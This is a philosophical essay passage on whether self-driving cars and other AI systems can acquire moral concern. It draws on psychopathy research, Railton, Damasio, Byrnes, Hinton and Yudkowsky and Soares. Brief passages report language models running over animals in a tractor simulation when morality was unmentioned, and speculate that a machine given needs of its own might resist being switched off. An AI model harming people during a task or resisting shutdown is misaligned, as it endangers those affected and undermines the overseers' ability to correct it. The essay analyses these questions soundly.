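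Other research suggests that psychopathy can affect both knowledge and concern. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which American online workers judged whether an action was acceptable, either by their own standards or by society's. If psychopathy affected only what people know about society's norms, it should have been equally related to both kinds of answer. The results suggested that people with more psychopathic traits differ in their own standards as well as in their grasp of society's. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* found that psychopathy impairs judgments about frightening people but has little effect on judgments about injuring them. Perhaps it is easier to learn from what people say that injuring someone is wrong, while recognising why it is wrong to frighten someone may depend more on sharing the fear.

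On balance, psychopathy mostly leaves knowledge of serious wrongs intact and mainly impairs concern. Language models have shown a similar gap. In the tractor simulation, most models avoided animals when the instructions mentioned morality and ran them over when the instructions didn't.

But psychopaths are a poor guide to what a machine without feelings would do, because they get bored and angry, and they want money and excitement. A low *w* is dangerous in them partly because these desires make *B* high. A driving system has no such desires, although its makers can create something similar by penalizing delay heavily.

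### Could a system learn to care by taking part?

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, Railton (2020) argues that a machine could acquire moral sensitivity without humanlike feelings. He points out that we already deal with agents that have goals and keep agreements but feel nothing, such as companies and governments.

His argument starts from how children learn. Babies need to predict the people around them, so they gradually build models of what others want, believe and intend. These models help the child to get fed, but they also contain much of what ethics requires, such as how an action will affect someone else and whether a harm was an accident. By the age of three or four, children use them to question an adult's rule if they think it harmful or unfair, and they give the harm as their reason.

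Railton suggests that a machine could go through a similar process. It would observe people and work alongside them. It would start out curious and willing to trust and cooperate, but would withdraw that willingness from anyone who abused it. Self-driving cars, for example, could learn in a crowded car park how to combine forcefulness with deference. To take someone's interests into account, a car would need to model that person's state and give that state weight for its own sake, but it wouldn't need to relive the person's experience.

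He also cites his students' answers to trolley problems as evidence that moral intuitions draw on such models. In each problem, someone can save five workers, but one person will die as a result.

| What the person does | Students who approve | Usual effect on trust in that person |
|---|---|---|
| Switches the trolley to a side track, where it kills one worker | about 80% | none |
| Pushes a large man off a footbridge to stop it | about 25% | lower |
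| Beckons a man onto the track, where his body stops it | about 35% | lower |
| Waves the five off the track, which leads another man onto it | 70–90% | none |

Beckoning involves no physical force, so a revulsion against pushing people can't fully explain the students' answers. Railton thinks the students ask themselves what kind of person would do this. He notes that these were informal classroom polls, but the pattern recurred every year.

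Railton's students judged cars differently. Throughout, most accepted a car that would swerve and kill one person on a walkway to save five on a crosswalk. When he first asked about a car that would kill its passenger to save the five, 35% approved, but over several years this rose to 65%. Railton suggests that they had stopped imagining the car as a person with a character and had begun to think about which general rule would be best. If so, people may not demand the right motives from a car, even though Purves and his colleagues demand them from a weapon.

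Railton's proposal faces two difficulties. First, children seem to start with more than the ability to predict. He describes toddlers who help a stranger without any reward, which suggests that they already want to help. Second, being able to model other people's interests is equally useful to a con artist. Railton replies to this sort of worry that people who exploit others depend on a community of cooperators and couldn't build one themselves. That may be a good reason for a society of machines to be cooperative, but it doesn't guarantee that any particular machine will be.

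The second is that Anderson's two patients grew up among caring people and were intelligent enough to learn from them, yet they didn't. Railton can answer that they were also bad at learning from consequences in general. In a card game, for example, they kept choosing the losing decks. This supports his view that ethical learning relies on the same abilities as other learning. He makes the same point about psychopaths, who tend to have trouble with attention and self-control. Whether or not he is right, a caring environment wasn't enough for people who couldn't respond to it normally.

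In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) describe more specifically what a machine's upbringing could involve. They follow Aristotle, who thought that people become virtuous through practice and that the young can't yet have practical wisdom because they lack experience. They describe three sources of feedback: other people's disapproval, reflection on one's own past actions, and the example of people who behave especially well. A self-driving car could get these from honking, reviews of its recorded journeys, and recordings of unusually careful drivers. None of these requires feelings, but somebody has to decide what counts as disapproval or as a good example. The training could also go wrong in the same ways as imitation learning.

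### Building in what biology supplies

If people need inborn drives before an upbringing can work, engineers might try to build such drives into machines. In 2019 Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who worked on both brain-damage studies described above, proposed one way to do this. Living things have to keep their temperature, energy and other internal conditions within limits, and Man and Damasio think feelings are how creatures like us register whether we are succeeding. They suggest building robots from soft materials full of sensors, so that the robots can be damaged and have to look after themselves. Things would then matter to the robot because they affected its survival.

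Giving a machine a need to stay intact answers Sparrow's complaint that nothing is at stake for it, but the machine would then care about itself rather than the people it could harm. A car with this need would rather hit a child than a concrete post, because the child would do it less damage. Man and Damasio recognise that a drive to feel good is not enough, and propose connecting the robot's feelings to those of others. But then the car would protect the child because of that connection, and an engineer could give the child's safety a high value directly, without first making the car fear damage to itself. A machine with needs of its own might also resist being switched off, and if it could suffer, people would have duties towards it.

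Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, divides the brain into a large part that learns from experience and a smaller part, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, that genes largely wire in advance. The smaller part supplies the rewards that train the larger one. In his account, social drives begin with crude inborn cues, such as the face-like patterns that attract newborns. Through learning, the thought of another person's joy or pain can later set off an inborn reaction. He argues that an AI that learned like a brain but lacked these drives would behave like a psychopath no matter how kindly people raised it, so researchers should find out how the drives work and build in something similar.

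Anderson's patients fit this account well. The main objection is that nobody yet knows the wiring in enough detail to copy it, and Byrnes presents his own version as a sketch. Human social drives also include envy, spite and favouritism towards one's own group, so a faithful copy would reproduce those problems.

More generally, the AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that genes can build a detector for a simple pattern but can't refer directly to a concept that a person learns later, such as "child" or "death". Each brain forms these concepts during its own life, so genes can't specify in advance which neurons will represent them. A gene therefore can't simply make people care about children. Genes have to rely on crude cues and later learning, which may be why the baby schema makes people protective of puppies too.

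Engineers can't copy a finished human value from biology because, as Turner points out, biology doesn't contain one. But they have options that genes don't, such as labeling a million photographs of children, attaching a penalty to the label and examining the network afterwards. The network may still learn a shortcut instead of the concept, as the crawling baby example showed, but engineers can look for the error and retrain the network, whereas evolution could correct a bad cue only over many generations.

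Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, proposed in August 2025 that developers give "maternal instincts" to AI systems much more intelligent than people. The only example he could find of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby and its mother. He admitted that he didn't know how to build such an instinct.

The example is encouraging in that a mother's care doesn't depend on the baby's ability to enforce it. But mothers often overrule their children, and an adult may not want a machine to treat him as an infant. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected that AI should instead protect human dignity and agency. A mother also puts her own child first, so a car with maternal feelings for its passengers might take risks with other people's safety. A pedestrian would be safer with a car that had no feelings but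 a high penalty for hitting people.

### Kindness as an accident

In *Human Values Are Contingent*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that people are kind because of accidents that machine learning won't repeat. For example, we wince when we see someone drop a rock on their toe. They guess that this began because our ancestors needed to predict friends and rivals, and the easiest way was to use their own brains as a model of other people's. In their account, the brain didn't keep this simulation fully separate from its own feelings, so another person's pain came to hurt a little.

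An AI has no toes and doesn't start with a humanlike brain, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself. It can learn to predict that a rock landing on someone's toes will hurt, without wincing itself. Accidents of culture also shaped human morality. Yudkowsky and Soares think the belief that God made all people equal played a large part in ending most slavery, and doubt history would have reached the same result without some such belief. They reject the idea that we could raise an AI like a child, because human culture makes people kind by acting on human brains and would affect another kind of mind differently.

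The evolutionary story is speculative, as they acknowledge, but the conclusion that predicting doesn't automatically lead to caring is well supported. Psychopaths can often predict what will hurt others without caring, and the models on the tractors identified what the tractors were driving over.

A machine without feelings or an upbringing might still be made to protect people in some other way. Yudkowsky and Soares compare human values to the blood in a human arm. A robot arm works without blood because it is powered differently. They use the comparison to warn against expecting machines to have human traits, but by the same reasoning a machine might do what a kind person would do without being kind. They are pessimistic because developers would have to get this right for a superintelligence and couldn't try again after a failure. A driving system has a much narrower task, and its developers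 can correct it after a mistake, although the mistake may already have hurt someone.

### Guide dogs and carthorses

People have long lived alongside capable agents that aren't moral agents. A sheepdog doesn't reflect on what it owes the sheep, and a police dog can't question the law. Some philosophers think such animals are the right model for AI. Medieval courts sometimes tried pigs for killing people. That now seems absurd because we expect the owner to train the animal, restrain it and pay for the damage. How much we restrict an animal also depends on its species and where it is kept. A family may keep a spaniel with few restrictions but not a tiger, and an animal that is safe on a farm may not be safe in a playground.

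On this view, a driving system has to behave safely in the places where its owner is allowed to use it, and the owner has to answer for it when it doesn't. The system doesn't need to understand why children matter. The view fits the German law that limits autonomous vehicles to defined areas. It also avoids the dispute about remorse, since a blind person can trust a guide dog near traffic whether or not the dog can feel guilt.

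Guide dogs also learn to disobey. If the handler tells the dog to cross when a car is coming, a well-trained dog stays where it is. Railton likewise thinks safe machines must sometimes be able to refuse a command. The Waymo in Austin instead followed a remote worker's mistaken answer. Teaching a car to stay put in such cases would require no more moral insight than the dog has.

The comparison with dogs is less favourable to machines in another respect, because dogs are social animals that feel fear and attachment, and people have bred them for thousands of years to get on with humans. They show that something can be safe without being a moral agent, but not that it can be safe without feelings. A trainer can also rely on much shared biology that nobody has to teach, such as a reluctance to walk off a cliff. A self-driving car has only what its developers put in or what it picked up from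 the data, so it needs much more testing than a dog before it goes near a school.

The comparison with animal breeding may also stop working as machines become more capable, because breeders have never had to deal with animals that could argue with them. Railton expects that people will eventually have to negotiate with some artificial agents, as they do with companies, and an agent that can negotiate can also ask why it should accept the terms. A car that only has to get someone across town without hitting anybody doesn't raise that problem, and is probably more like a carthorse than a colleague.
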